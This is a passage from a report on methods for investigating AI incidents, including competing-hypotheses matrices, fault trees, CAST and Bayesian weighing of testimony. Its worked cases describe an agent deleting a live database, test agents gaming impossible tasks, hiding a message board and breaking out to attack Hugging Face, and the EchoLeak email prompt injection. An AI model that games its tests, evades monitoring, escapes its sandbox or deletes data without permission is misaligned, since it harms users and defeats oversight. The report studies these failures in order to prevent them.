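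The dismissed engineer's account needs to be tested in the same way. One hypothesis is that the engineer knows the old version made similar attempts and is blaming the update to win an employment dispute. The old version's logs could refute this. If they showed no such attempts over a large number of jobs, the engineer's account would be more credible, even though the engineer would still have a motive to lie.

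Honest error should have its own column in the matrix, separate from deception, because the two leave different evidence. A mistaken witness will often have told colleagues the same thing at the time, before there was anything to gain from it, while a deceptive witness is more likely to have changed the story when the dispute began.

One deception hypothesis is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to tag the agents' motives, shaded the tags to make the attackers look better. People could test this by rereading a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the tags. If the hypothesis is true, they should find worse motives than Sol did. Until someone does this, the hypothesis remains open. It would cast more doubt on the tags than on the evidence about the flags, because the agents' own messages record that they had worked out how to calculate the flags.

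### Faults in the scoring

Heuer's counting rule gives almost no weight to supporting evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were hoping to come across something interesting. This would be expected if the agents wanted access generally, but it has almost no effect on the ranking because it doesn't contradict an interest in the scorer.

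Analysis of competing hypotheses ranks explanations by how little evidence contradicts them, which benefits vague explanations most. Suppose one explanation correctly predicts four surprising facts and fits a fifth badly, while another predicts nothing and so contradicts nothing. The second explanation ranks higher, although most investigators would rightly prefer the first.

Heuer borrowed the rule from the scientific practice of trying to refute a theory. That practice works well for general claims. For example, a single unprompted deletion refutes the claim that a model never deletes files without asking. But investigators mostly deal with claims about one event, such as the claim that a training change caused a particular deletion, and one piece of conflicting evidence rarely refutes such a claim. The evidence may itself be wrong, especially if it comes from a witness.

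ACH also has no step for base rates (how often each kind of cause occurs). Two explanations with the same marks against them tie in the matrix, even if one kind of cause is ten times as common as the other. An investigator can add the base rate as a row, but a single plus or minus expresses it only crudely.

A third fault is that the rule counts dependent evidence more than once. In the motive matrix, general access has two marks against it, one from the scorer tag and one from the solutions tag. One AI model produced both tags from the same transcripts, and at least 86 of the agents had both, so the tags are closer to one observation than to two. If the investigator merges them, general access has one mark against it and ties with obedience. A fact on which the two August reports agree should also usually have one row, because the reports share a source.

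Heuer mentions a refinement in which the analyst replaces the plus or minus with an estimate of how probable each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. This allows strong support to count and is close to a Bayesian calculation, but the analyst still has to add base rates and allow for witnesses who influenced one another.

### What experiments have found

The early tests were small. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, summarise one by Lehner and colleagues (2008) with 24 participants. They received evidence in stages, and later evidence supported a hypothesis that early evidence had conflicted with. The researchers measured confirmation bias by how far people's ratings of new evidence followed the hypothesis they already favoured. ACH reduced this bias among people without experience of analysis but not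 among experienced people, partly because the experienced group was already less biased. It did not appear to make people more willing to change their minds. Some participants in the comparison group may have known and used ACH.

Dhami and colleagues ran a larger test themselves, with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half the analysts, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training and then had to use ACH on a task. The other half did the same task however they liked. The task was to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts had 12 clues, such as his age and languages, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe and what share of the population each tribe made up.

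ACH made no clear difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 analysts who used it picked the most likely tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. An experiment this small could miss a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

Only 12% of the analysts with ACH training used the population shares, compared with 52% of those without it, and the shares mattered in this task. The Conda made up 30% of the population and the Acanda 5%. If the clues were independent of one another, the correct probabilities were 46% for the Conda and 8% for the Acanda. Dividing each tribe's probability by its population share shows how strongly the clues alone favoured it, about 1.5 for the Conda and 1.6 for the Acanda. Someone who ignored the population shares would therefore have judged the two tribes about equally likely, although the man was nearly six times as likely to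 be a Conda as an Acanda.

Most of the trained analysts did not follow the counting rule either. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested ACH as people use it after brief training, rather than exactly as Heuer wrote it. That is probably the more useful test for an investigator who is thinking of adopting ACH.

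The same 50 analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group, though the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. ACH did make its users far better at judging which clues were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But among ACH users, this skill had almost no connection with accuracy. The matrix seems to have helped them find the best evidence, but the scoring method then made poor use of it.

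Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than the training did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Also averaging the answers of all 50 analysts reduced it by 61% in total. Groups of two or three analysts were enough for most of the gain from averaging, and that is a realistic number of investigators for an AI incident.

*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2020) found no advantage for ACH. The researchers gave 191 law students either information about ACH or general information about biases. The students read about a criminal case with a main suspect and chose questions to investigate from a list of 24. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect and gave more weight to the exonerating evidence, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. The researchers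 also concluded that participants did not seem to have applied ACH properly, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

When testimony is contested, the evidence itself may also be false. In the tribe experiment, the captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could rely on everything he had said. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) tested ACH with evidence that might be wrong and again found no advantage. Across six experiments, ACH has brought little or no overall benefit to people's judgement and may have done some harm, though parts of it may be useful.

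The usual layout of the ACH matrix may not be the best one. In a more recent experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university chose between two hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence. Some saw an ACH matrix, some saw the same matrix turned on its side, with the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top, and some read ordinary text. The researchers designed the task so that people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and people who also considered contrary evidence would choose the other. Only the group with the sideways matrix was significantly less likely to choose the hypothesis that the supporting evidence alone suggested. Turning the matrix is easy, so it is worth trying, although it may not work as well with four or five hypotheses.

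The layout made no difference to whether people noticed changes in the credibility of the evidence, but the way they weighed the evidence might. In a companion study of 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, 98% of those who weighed evidence on both sides changed their choice when the credibility of the evidence changed. Of the nine participants who relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes, only three changed theirs. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is worrying because investigators might use ACH when witnesses are unreliable.

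### Does it at least leave a better record?

Supporters can answer that ACH has benefits besides accuracy. Heuer recommends it particularly for controversial issues, because the matrix leaves an audit trail showing what the analyst considered. The method also makes the analyst consider every rival explanation. Both benefits would be valuable in a dispute over an AI incident, where the losing side will want to know why the investigator rejected its account.

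The audit trail was less reliable than it sounds. Dhami and colleagues found that the final conclusion matched the analyst's own matrix in only 16 of 25 cases. In the comparison group, the conclusion matched the analyst's earlier working in all 16 cases the researchers could check. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring consistently from one piece of evidence to the next. The other matrices could have seriously misled a reader about how the analyst reached the conclusion.

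ACH does make an analyst's reasoning easier to check. All 25 ACH users left a table to examine, whereas nine of the 25 other analysts left no working that the researchers could compare with their conclusions. If a matrix is inconsistent, a critic can at least see the inconsistency. Heuer also allows analysts to disagree with their matrix, but he tells them to go back and add whatever is missing, so a mismatch in the final version fails his own standard.

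The evidence that ACH helps people identify rival explanations is even weaker. In the tribe experiment, 23 of the 25 ACH users and all 25 of the other participants identified all four possibilities, but the instructions had named the tribes, whereas real investigators have to think of the explanations themselves. Dhami and colleagues cite two reports on a group of 27 junior engineers, in which those who used ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than those who used other techniques.

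In its first disclosure, Hugging Face raised two possibilities about the attacker's model, and neither was the true explanation, the escaped test. A matrix with only those two columns would have ranked one false explanation above another, however carefully someone filled it in. A column for "something else" would have helped a little by keeping the list open when evidence fitted neither explanation well.

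Having people with different views draw up the list may help more. Dhami and colleagues also describe an experiment in which nine groups of three students used a version of ACH for teams. Confirmation bias persisted in every group but was stronger where the members had started with similar beliefs. The people who list the explanations after an AI incident should therefore include someone who doubts the company's account and someone who finds it plausible.

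ACH is more useful as a worksheet than as a way of reaching a verdict. In the tribe experiment, 92% of participants who used ACH listed all the relevant evidence, compared with 68% of the others, and 60% checked whether their conclusion depended on a few assumptions, compared with 4%. Investigators can adopt these habits without using ACH's tally to choose a hypothesis. Two or three investigators can each fill in the matrix before discussing it, and save dated copies. Anyone whose conclusion later differs from their own matrix should write down which row they no longer believe and why.

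## Root-cause analysis and its systems variants

Analysis of competing hypotheses helps an investigator choose between explanations that exclude one another, but most incidents have several causes acting together. Root-cause analysis is the usual name for deciding which of those causes to fix. The term covers many methods, most of which follow four steps: collect the data, chart the events and conditions that led to the harm, identify the root causes and recommend changes. *Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a 2025 study of long-term care, applied these steps in turn. Much of the evidence on how root-cause analysis goes wrong comes from hospitals, which borrowed the approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

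### The five whys

The simplest version comes from Toyota, where the engineer Taiichi Ohno told staff to ask "why" five times about any problem. The investigator asks why the problem happened, then why that cause arose, and continues until reaching a cause that someone can fix, which may take more or fewer than five questions.

*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) applies the method to a hospital case in which a patient received another patient's medicine. Nobody had checked the patient's wristband because it was missing. It was missing because the printer was broken, and the printer was broken because a label had jammed, which happened because the printer was badly designed. An investigator could equally start by asking why two patients with similar names shared a room. Staff could not rearrange the beds because there were too few nurses, as some had caught norovirus. They caught it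 because staff had skipped infection controls, and staff skipped those because the culture was to "just get the job done". Every step in both chains could be true, but the first leads to a new printer and the second to a change of culture.

Card also shows a full diagram of the same case, with 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. An analyst using the five whys would identify one or two of these. The last "why" is also not necessarily the best place to act. A device that released medicine only after scanning the right wristband would prevent the error regardless of what had happened to the printer.

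Even a sound causal chain can lead to a fix that fails. The evening lights at the Lincoln Memorial in Washington attracted swarms of midges, and the water used to wash off their remains was damaging the stone. Switching the lights on an hour later cut the number of midges by about 85%, but tourists complained that they could not take photographs, and the lights went back to the old schedule.

When testimony is contested, the wording of the first question can decide the result. In the dental case, the company would ask why the agent *could* delete live data and arrive at the token, while the dismissed engineer would ask why it *tried* to and arrive at the training change. Each could do so without saying anything false. Card concludes that the five whys should be used only for teaching, not for investigations. That seems right for any incident in which the parties disagree, though the method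 may do little harm as a first pass at a small fault.

### Fault trees

A fault tree allows for several causes at once. The analyst writes the harm at the top and works downwards, asking what combination of events would produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

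Suppose that in the dental case deletions took effect immediately and nobody could undo them. The tree would look like this:

- The clinics lost their live appointments (AND)
  - The agent tried to delete the database (OR)
    - The training change made it act without asking (T)
    - It took the missing label as an instruction to delete (L)
  - The token gave access to live data (A)
  - Nothing delayed or reversed the deletion (N)

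With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the loss is (T + L)·A·N, which expands to T·A·N + L·A·N. These two products are the minimal cut sets, meaning combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm but would not be enough if any one event were removed.

The cut sets show which repairs would work. A and N appear in both, so limiting the token or delaying deletions would have prevented the loss whoever is right about the agent. Retraining the model would break only the first set, and rewriting its instructions would break only the second. If a cut set contained only one event, that event alone could cause the harm.

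Analysts can also put probabilities on a tree. If the agent attempts such a deletion in one job in 100, and one customer in 50 has an over-broad token, the two should coincide in about one job in 5,000. This assumes the events are independent. If customers who set up their accounts hastily tend to create broad tokens and also write vague instructions, the true rate will be higher.

### CAST and the controls that seemed adequate

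Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that chains and trees direct attention to parts that broke, whereas accidents can happen when every part works as designed. Railway's interface, for example, was working as designed when it deleted PocketOS's data. In her method, causal analysis based on system theory (CAST), investigators ask which controls should have prevented the loss and why each seemed adequate at the time. A control can be software, a procedure or a person with the power to stop something.

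An investigator using CAST works roughly as follows:

1. Define the loss and the dangerous state that led to it.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what was supposed to keep the system safe, what each could command, and what each could observe.
3. Examine each part of that structure. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list four things to record: its safety responsibilities, the unsafe actions it took, the circumstances that explain them, and any errors in its picture of the situation.
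4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as warnings that did not reach the right people.
5. Recommend changes to the controls.

The notes use the example of Comair Flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after its pilots took off from a runway that was too short. They chose the wrong runway, but that does not explain why it looked like the right one. Construction had changed the route to the correct runway, for instance, and the pilots' charts did not show the change.

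OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July 2026 shows what these questions can add. OpenAI rebuilt the package store, blocked the known flaw and restricted the requests agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. These measures look reasonable as the repair of a hacked server.

The repair did not account for agents looking for another way in. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents built their new message board by creating folders, which they could do with the minimal permissions they needed to install software. The earliest runs in the outsiders' data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by OpenAI's timeline agents reached the internet just after midnight. If the leaders had missed the significance of the agents' communication, as OpenAI says, they probably misunderstood the danger, and another software patch would not have corrected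 that. A better remedy is a rule that someone who understands the agents' behaviour must approve a restart. OpenAI says it will set out who decides on pausing runs and restoring systems after such incidents.

The same questions about the on-call staff's decision on 27 June have no public answers. Server logs rarely show what people believed, so CAST depends more on candid witnesses than a fault tree does. An investigator who cannot interview the people involved can still list the controls that failed, but must leave much of the third step blank.

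### Causes inside and around an AI agent

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for what to look for inside an AI agent, which general methods like these don't specify. They adapted it from methods for analysing human error, and it divides causes into three categories. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors come from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors are mistakes in how it handled the task. The table applies these categories to the dental case.

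| Factor | What it includes | Most useful records | Question in the dental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, supporting software | Change logs, technical documentation, logs from the supporting software | Did the update make the agent quicker to delete? |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information available | The user's instructions, outside text the agent read, tool permissions and errors | Was there an instruction about labels, and what could the token reach? |
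| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | The agent's reasoning, replies and actions | Did the agent realise that the database was live? |

Reasoning and actions help with all three categories. The word "cognitive" refers to visible errors in behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

The four kinds of cognitive error need different fixes. The dental agent may have overlooked a sign that the database was live (observation) or seen the sign and missed its meaning (understanding). It may have understood the risk and gone ahead anyway (decision-making), or meant to delete something else and named the wrong database (action). A clearer warning might help with errors of observation and understanding but would do little for errors of decision-making.

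Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to the company in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data. The system factor was the supporting software's failure to filter the email, and the contextual factor was the malicious email. But the public record was not enough to tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The model's reasoning might have settled this, but Microsoft had not published it.

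Access to records can also bias the result. An investigator who has only the customer's files will find contextual causes more easily than system ones, even if the training was at fault.

The framework also has no obvious place for decisions by staff, such as letting a test continue after an alert. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. For a failure at a company like OpenAI, it makes sense to use their framework for the agents and CAST for the people and controls around them.

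### A fault tree for the Hugging Face attack

The public evidence supports a small tree with five basic events:

- Agents broke into Hugging Face (AND)
  - Agents looked for a forbidden way to pass their test (AND)
    - Training had left the model disposed to go beyond its limits (D)
    - Some tasks were impossible to solve as instructed (I)
  - Agents shared a package store that let them reach one another and the internet (R)
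  - Nothing stopped them (AND)
    - OpenAI restarted the tests after warnings (S)
    - No automated monitor was reading the agents' reasoning (M)

The evidence for these events varies in quality. It also matters whether the evidence shows only that a condition existed or also how it arose.

| Event | Evidence that it was present | Evidence of how it arose |
|---|---|---|
| D: disposition | Records: agents' transcripts | Company statement that training rewarded similar behaviour; nothing public isolates the source |
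| I: impossible tasks | Records: transcripts, plus the test creators' estimate of 30–40% | Published explanation: it is hard to know in advance whether a weakness is usable |
| R: shared store | Records: transcripts and the message board | Company statement: it supplied software without direct internet access |
| S: restart | Records that tests were running from 7 July; company statement about the earlier warnings | Company statement about the repairs; nothing public on why staff let the run continue on 27 June |
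| M: no monitor | Company statement | Company statement: such monitoring had focused on internal coding work |

The outsiders' records are strongest on what the agents did and the tools they used. Explanations of why OpenAI had arranged things that way come almost entirely from OpenAI. An investigator who wanted a root cause with good independent support would therefore favor the impossible tasks or the shared store, which are the best documented, even though other causes may matter more.

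The evidence that impossible tasks mattered is fairly strong. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks on the message board. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one of the other 700 (93/198 divided by 7/700). Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, so the figure measures the effect of both.

Drawing the tree also shows that two safeguards, keeping agents apart from one another and keeping them off the internet, both depended on the package store. R would therefore appear twice in a more detailed tree, and R·R reduces to R. Breaking out still took further flaws in the store's software, but two barriers that share a component offer less protection than they seem to. OpenAI has since removed the store from that research environment.

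Event M needs correcting because the alert of 27 June did not lead staff to stop the run. M should sit under an OR gate with another event, X, in which staff receive an alert but do not stop the tests. Better monitoring removes M but not X. Under its new procedure, which also addresses X, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

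Engineers developed fault trees for machines, whose parts do not search for a way around a repair. When OpenAI closed one route, its agents found another within days. In May, some agents had also reached the internet through a separate web-access service. A tree of the July attack lists only the route the agents took, so an analyst who relies on its cut sets will tend to overestimate how much closing that route would help.

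### How the sequence shapes the cause

Drawing a causal chain or tree requires an account of what happened and in what order. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* makes this the first step of root-cause analysis, telling reviewers to define a "story arc" that includes the moments when events could have gone differently. This works well when everyone accepts the account, but when it is contested, whoever supplied it has already chosen which moments the analyst will consider.

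The period that OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues examine began on 26 June because, it told them, a model first gained administrator access to the package store that day. OpenAI's own technical timeline begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the store. The choice of date affects which cause looks fundamental:

- From April or May, the story is about training runs in which agents learned to work around missing tools.
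- From 26 June, it begins with a software flaw that gave agents control of a server.
- From 7 July, it begins with a decision to restart tests that contained impossible tasks.

All three accounts fit the same facts, and OpenAI's reason for its choice is sensible. But a tree that starts on 26 June would have no branch for training unless the analyst added one from outside the agreed period.

Part of the sequence also depends on OpenAI's word. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the store's message board was wiped on 6 July. OpenAI attested that the researchers were missing no critical steps between 26 June and that date. They mark such points with phrases like "OpenAI stated", which shows readers where the independent evidence stops. Other investigators should also mark these points, preferably by giving a source for every line of the chronology. They can also draw the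 tree from two different starting dates. If the root cause changes, the starting date is part of the dispute and should be discussed in the report.

### Fixes that work under both accounts

Investigators can sometimes recommend repairs before settling a dispute. They can work out the cut sets under each account and look for events that appear in all of them.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how much the attack depended on an unusual combination of conditions. OpenAI's account gives the cut sets D·I·R·S·M and D·I·R·S·X. A strong reading of the critics' account treats the impossible tasks (I) as just one possible trigger, which reduces the sets to D·R·S·M and D·R·S·X.

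Removing impossible tasks from the test would therefore fix the problem only if OpenAI is right. D, R and S appear in every set, so removing any one of them would work on either account, but some are more practical to remove than others. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what produced the disposition (D), so outsiders cannot confidently recommend a specific change to training. Delaying the restart (R) would only have postponed the problem unless staff had used the time to understand the message board. Engineers could immediately give each agent a separate package store, which removes S, or combine monitoring with a duty to stop, which removes M and X together.

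This approach has a drawback when one party prefers the shared fix. In the dental case, limiting the token works whichever account of the agent's behaviour is true, but the company also favours it because it leaves the model unchanged. If the investigation ends there, the company's account of the cause will in effect have prevailed without proof, and the same model may do damage through some other permission. The report should recommend the token fix immediately, list the training change as unresolved, and say who must produce what evidence by when. The dental company's evidence could be a comparison of the old and new versions on the same task.

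### Whether different analysts find the same causes

A root cause is more convincing if several analysts find it independently. Card thinks it unlikely that any two teams would produce exactly the same five whys. The competing chains of whys he presents make that plausible, but he wrote all of them himself, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often separate teams would disagree.

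Studies of investigators' methods give indirect evidence. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg and colleagues examined eight accident investigation manuals. They argued that every manual contains a model of how accidents happen and which factors matter, and that the causes investigators find reflect that model. All eight models were fairly elaborate but still traced causes in a line from one event to the next. In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (2011), Cedergren and Petersen compared national accident investigation boards. They describe the choice of where to stop investigating as arbitrary, so that the causes a report emphasises depend largely on its investigators' assumptions.

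This is a good reason to expect disagreement, but it does not show how often two teams with the same file would disagree. A direct test would be to give several teams identical records of one incident, have the teams work separately and compare their trees. A company could do this on a small scale by asking two analysts to work separately for a day. Agreement would still be weak evidence if both analysts had used the same manual or relied on the company's chronology.

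One reply to Lundberg and colleagues is that investigators need assumptions to decide where to look. The practical question is then how to find what a method leaves out, which Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) address in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*. They trace blind spots to gaps in investigators' methods and to work pressures, which can lead people to skip parts of a method they know well. Combining Ezell and colleagues' framework with CAST would help with the gaps, since each covers things the other misses, but it would not reduce the pressure of a six-day visit.

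In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) focus more on how organisations use the results. They describe a hospital where a surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye. Investigators blamed the presence of two lenses in the operating room and a failure to double-check. The hospital responded with a new protocol, training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient.

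Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with root-cause analysis. The name suggests a single cause. Local teams often lack the skills of professional accident investigators, and they may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" that leaves out anything the organisation cannot or does not want to change. Recommendations are often weak, and estimates of the share that organisations carry out range from 45% to 70%. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research by Kellogg and colleagues in which the most common remedies were training and reinforcing existing policies.

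Choosing a convenient cause may be a particular danger in AI incidents because several organisations usually share the causes. The creators of ExploitGym wrote the impossible tasks, JFrog makes the package store's software, and OpenAI trained the models and ran the tests. Each could point to a cause that one of the others should fix. Peerally and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which the investigating organisation takes responsibility for problems it has no power to correct.

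Finding the right cause does not guarantee the right repair either. In a follow-up, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg and colleagues studied how factors other than causes affect what investigators recommend. An AI company might accept that training caused an incident and still change only the permissions, because retraining would take months. Readers can see that compromise if the report gives the cause and the reason for the chosen fix separately.

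Root-cause analysis (RCA) still has defenders. Patient Safety Solutions' column *Trolling the RCA* (2017) maintained that "the RCA is not dead", after the column had defended the method the year before. A 2025 review of investigations in community mental health services, *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, found that RCA was the dominant approach in over 80% of the literature. According to the review, RCA gives organisations a systematic response that staff need not find threatening, but it oversimplifies causes and is poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide.

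Peerally and colleagues would keep root-cause analysis but call for professional investigators, a recognised role for patients and families, and analysis of many incidents together. Those changes would answer most of their criticisms, since a skilled and independent team is less likely to settle for a convenient cause or a weak remedy such as a poster. The team would still have to choose where to stop. Investigators can at least write down a stopping rule before they start, such as continuing until they reach a condition that a named organisation controls and whose correction would also have prevented similar incidents. Critics can then challenge the rule, and investigators will find it harder to stop early because the next "why" is awkward.

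## Bayesian reconstruction from conflicting evidence

Bayesian reconstruction quantifies how much a witness's statement should change an investigator's view when another witness contradicts it. The investigator starts with odds on the rival explanations and uses Bayes' rule to adjust them for each statement and record. A fault tree shows which combinations of events could have caused a loss, but not how much weight to give conflicting testimony.

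### Bayes' rule in odds form

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the version of the rule that is easiest to use when two explanations compete:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are how many times more probable one explanation is than the other before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. When the evidence is a witness's statement about a hypothesis H, the likelihood ratio is

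P(says it | H) / P(says it | not H)

where the vertical bar means "given". A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio above 1 raises the odds of H, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3/(1 + 3), or 75%, but only if the two explanations exclude each other and no third one is possible.

People often confuse the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Suppose blood from a crime scene matches a defendant's, and 5% of unrelated people would match by chance. If there was a 1% chance before the test that the blood was the defendant's, the match raises it to about 17%, not to the 95% that people might infer from the 5% figure. Similarly, a developer might report that a sound model makes a certain error in only one run in 1,000. That rate doesn't show that a model that made the error is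 faulty, because a faulty model might make it just as rarely.

### What a statement or a silence is worth

A self-serving statement can't move the odds much. If H is the explanation the company gives, the likelihood ratio is P(statement | H) / P(statement | not H). The numerator can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 / P(statement | not H). If a company would blame a permissions error 60% of the time even when its training was at fault, its statement, even if true, can multiply the odds of a permissions error by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

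A statement against the speaker's interest can change the odds a lot, because few people would make it if it were false. Suppose a company would admit a training fault in 20% of cases where there was one and in 1% of cases where there wasn't. An admission would then multiply the odds of a training fault by 20. But an admission can also serve the speaker's interest, since a company might admit a small fault to stop people looking for a larger one.

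In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that training had rewarded cheating, an admission it had little to gain by inventing. It also called the attack the result of a rare coincidence, but it had reason to say so whether or not it was true, so that claim deserves much less weight.

A witness's silence doesn't change the odds of a training fault if a contract makes silence equally likely whether or not training was at fault, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. The company's response to a request to release the witness from the contract can be more informative. If the company would refuse 80% of the time when its training was at fault and 40% of the time when it wasn't, a refusal doubles the odds of a training fault.

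### The deleted database in numbers

For a first calculation in the dental case, the investigator treats the company's account (a permissions error) and the dismissed engineer's (a training change) as mutually exclusive. Either the token was too broad and the old version would also have deleted the database, or the agent was meant to have access to live data and the new training made it misuse that access. The investigator starts with even odds and estimates how probable each witness's behaviour would be under each account.

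| Evidence | Probability if the training change was the cause | Probability if the permissions error was the cause | Likelihood ratio for the training change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company blames permissions | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Engineer blames training | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Colleague stays silent | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 |

The colleague's silence is slightly more likely under the training account because, if the model had behaved normally, the company might have allowed the colleague to confirm it. Multiplying the three ratios gives odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favor of the training change, or a probability of about 78%.

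Almost all of that comes from the engineer's testimony. Someone contesting a dismissal might well blame the training whatever had happened. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.1, the engineer's ratio would be 1.5, and the testimony would leave the probability that the training change was the cause at about 51%, almost where it started. The investigator should therefore spend time on that ratio before refining the others. For instance, a message in which the engineer warned about the update before being dismissed would be much harder to explain as a product of the dispute.

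A replay could make the engineer's testimony less important. Suppose investigators run both versions of the agent on the same job and get a result that is ten times as likely if the training change was the cause as if it was not. The odds that the change was the cause rise to about 35 to 1, a probability of 97%. With the lower likelihood ratio for the engineer's testimony, they still reach about 11 to 1, or 91%.

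### When both accounts are true

The calculation so far does not allow for the possibility that the token was too broad and the training change also made the agent attempt the deletion. The fault tree for this case suggested that combination, so it needs to be added as a third hypothesis.

If both faults were present, each side's account would be partly true. The company would probably blame permissions about as often as if permissions were the only fault (0.9), and the engineer would probably blame training about as often as if training were the only fault (0.5). The colleague would be silent with probability 0.95. To update the three hypotheses, the investigator multiplies each one's prior probability by the probability of each piece of evidence under that hypothesis, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

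| Hypothesis | Before the evidence | After the testimony | After the replay as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training change alone | 33% | 36% | 40% |
| Permissions error alone | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| Both | 33% | 54% | 59% |

"Both" is now the most probable hypothesis because it makes the company's and the engineer's statements likely at the same time. But this result depends on the starting probabilities. If the investigator had given "both" a 10% chance and split the rest evenly, the testimony would have raised it to just 21%.

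The conclusion about training depends less on the starting probabilities. The probability that the training change was involved, alone or with the token, is 90% with the first set and 82% with the second, while the probability that the token was involved falls from 64% to 38%. The replay can't settle whether the token was involved, because the new version of the agent would behave the same way in the test whether or not the original token was too broad. An investigator could settle it by looking up what the token allowed.

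The list still leaves out the model's own explanation, that its instructions were to delete anything without a label. Adding a hypothesis doesn't change the 3.5 to 1 odds between the two original accounts, but it lowers the probability of both. If the investigator thinks, after hearing the evidence, that there is a 30% chance the cause was something other than those two, the probability that it was the training change falls from 78% to 55%.

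### When witnesses depend on one another

An investigator can multiply likelihood ratios only if the statements are independent once the cause is known. Suppose a second former employee also blames the training change, and their statement would have a likelihood ratio of 5 if it were independent. The odds would then rise from 3.5:1 to nearly 18:1, a probability of about 95%. But if that person is only repeating what the engineer told them, the second statement was certain to follow the first under either account, so its ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3.5:1.

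When two witnesses' statements are partly dependent, the combined likelihood ratio is the first witness's ratio multiplied by the second's ratio *given what the first witness said*. This gives investigators another reason to find out what the second witness had heard and when.

Sally Clark's case shows the harm a false assumption of independence can do. Clark, a British mother, was tried for murder after her two infant sons died suddenly. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and he squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring the figure treats the deaths as independent, but a shared genetic or environmental cause could have made the second more likely after the first. The jury convicted Clark, and a court later overturned the conviction.

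Meadow's figure for two natural deaths also needed to be compared with the probability of two murders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy roughly estimates, again assuming independence, that a mother would kill two babies in 1 case in 100 million. Even on Meadow's figure, two natural deaths would therefore have been about 1.4 times as likely as two murders. An AI company can make the same mistake by showing that a training fault would be very unlikely without asking how likely the alternatives are.

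One witness's credibility can also affect how much another's evidence is worth, and it is easy to lose track of such links in a complicated inquiry. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Schum describes his analysis with Kadane of the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists charged with murder in 1920. He notes that Wade's testimony had value only to the extent that another witness, Pelser, was not credible.

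### Updating trust in the witness

An investigator rarely knows how reliable a witness is. Bovens and Hartmann, two philosophers, developed a way to revise confidence in the claim and in the witness together. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out the basic version. A witness is either reliable, and always right, or unreliable, and answers at random. If *r* is the chance that the witness is reliable, and *a* is the chance that an unreliable witness would make this claim, then

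P(says it | H) = r + (1 − r)a

P(says it | not H) = (1 − r)a

and the likelihood ratio is 1 + r/((1 − r)a).

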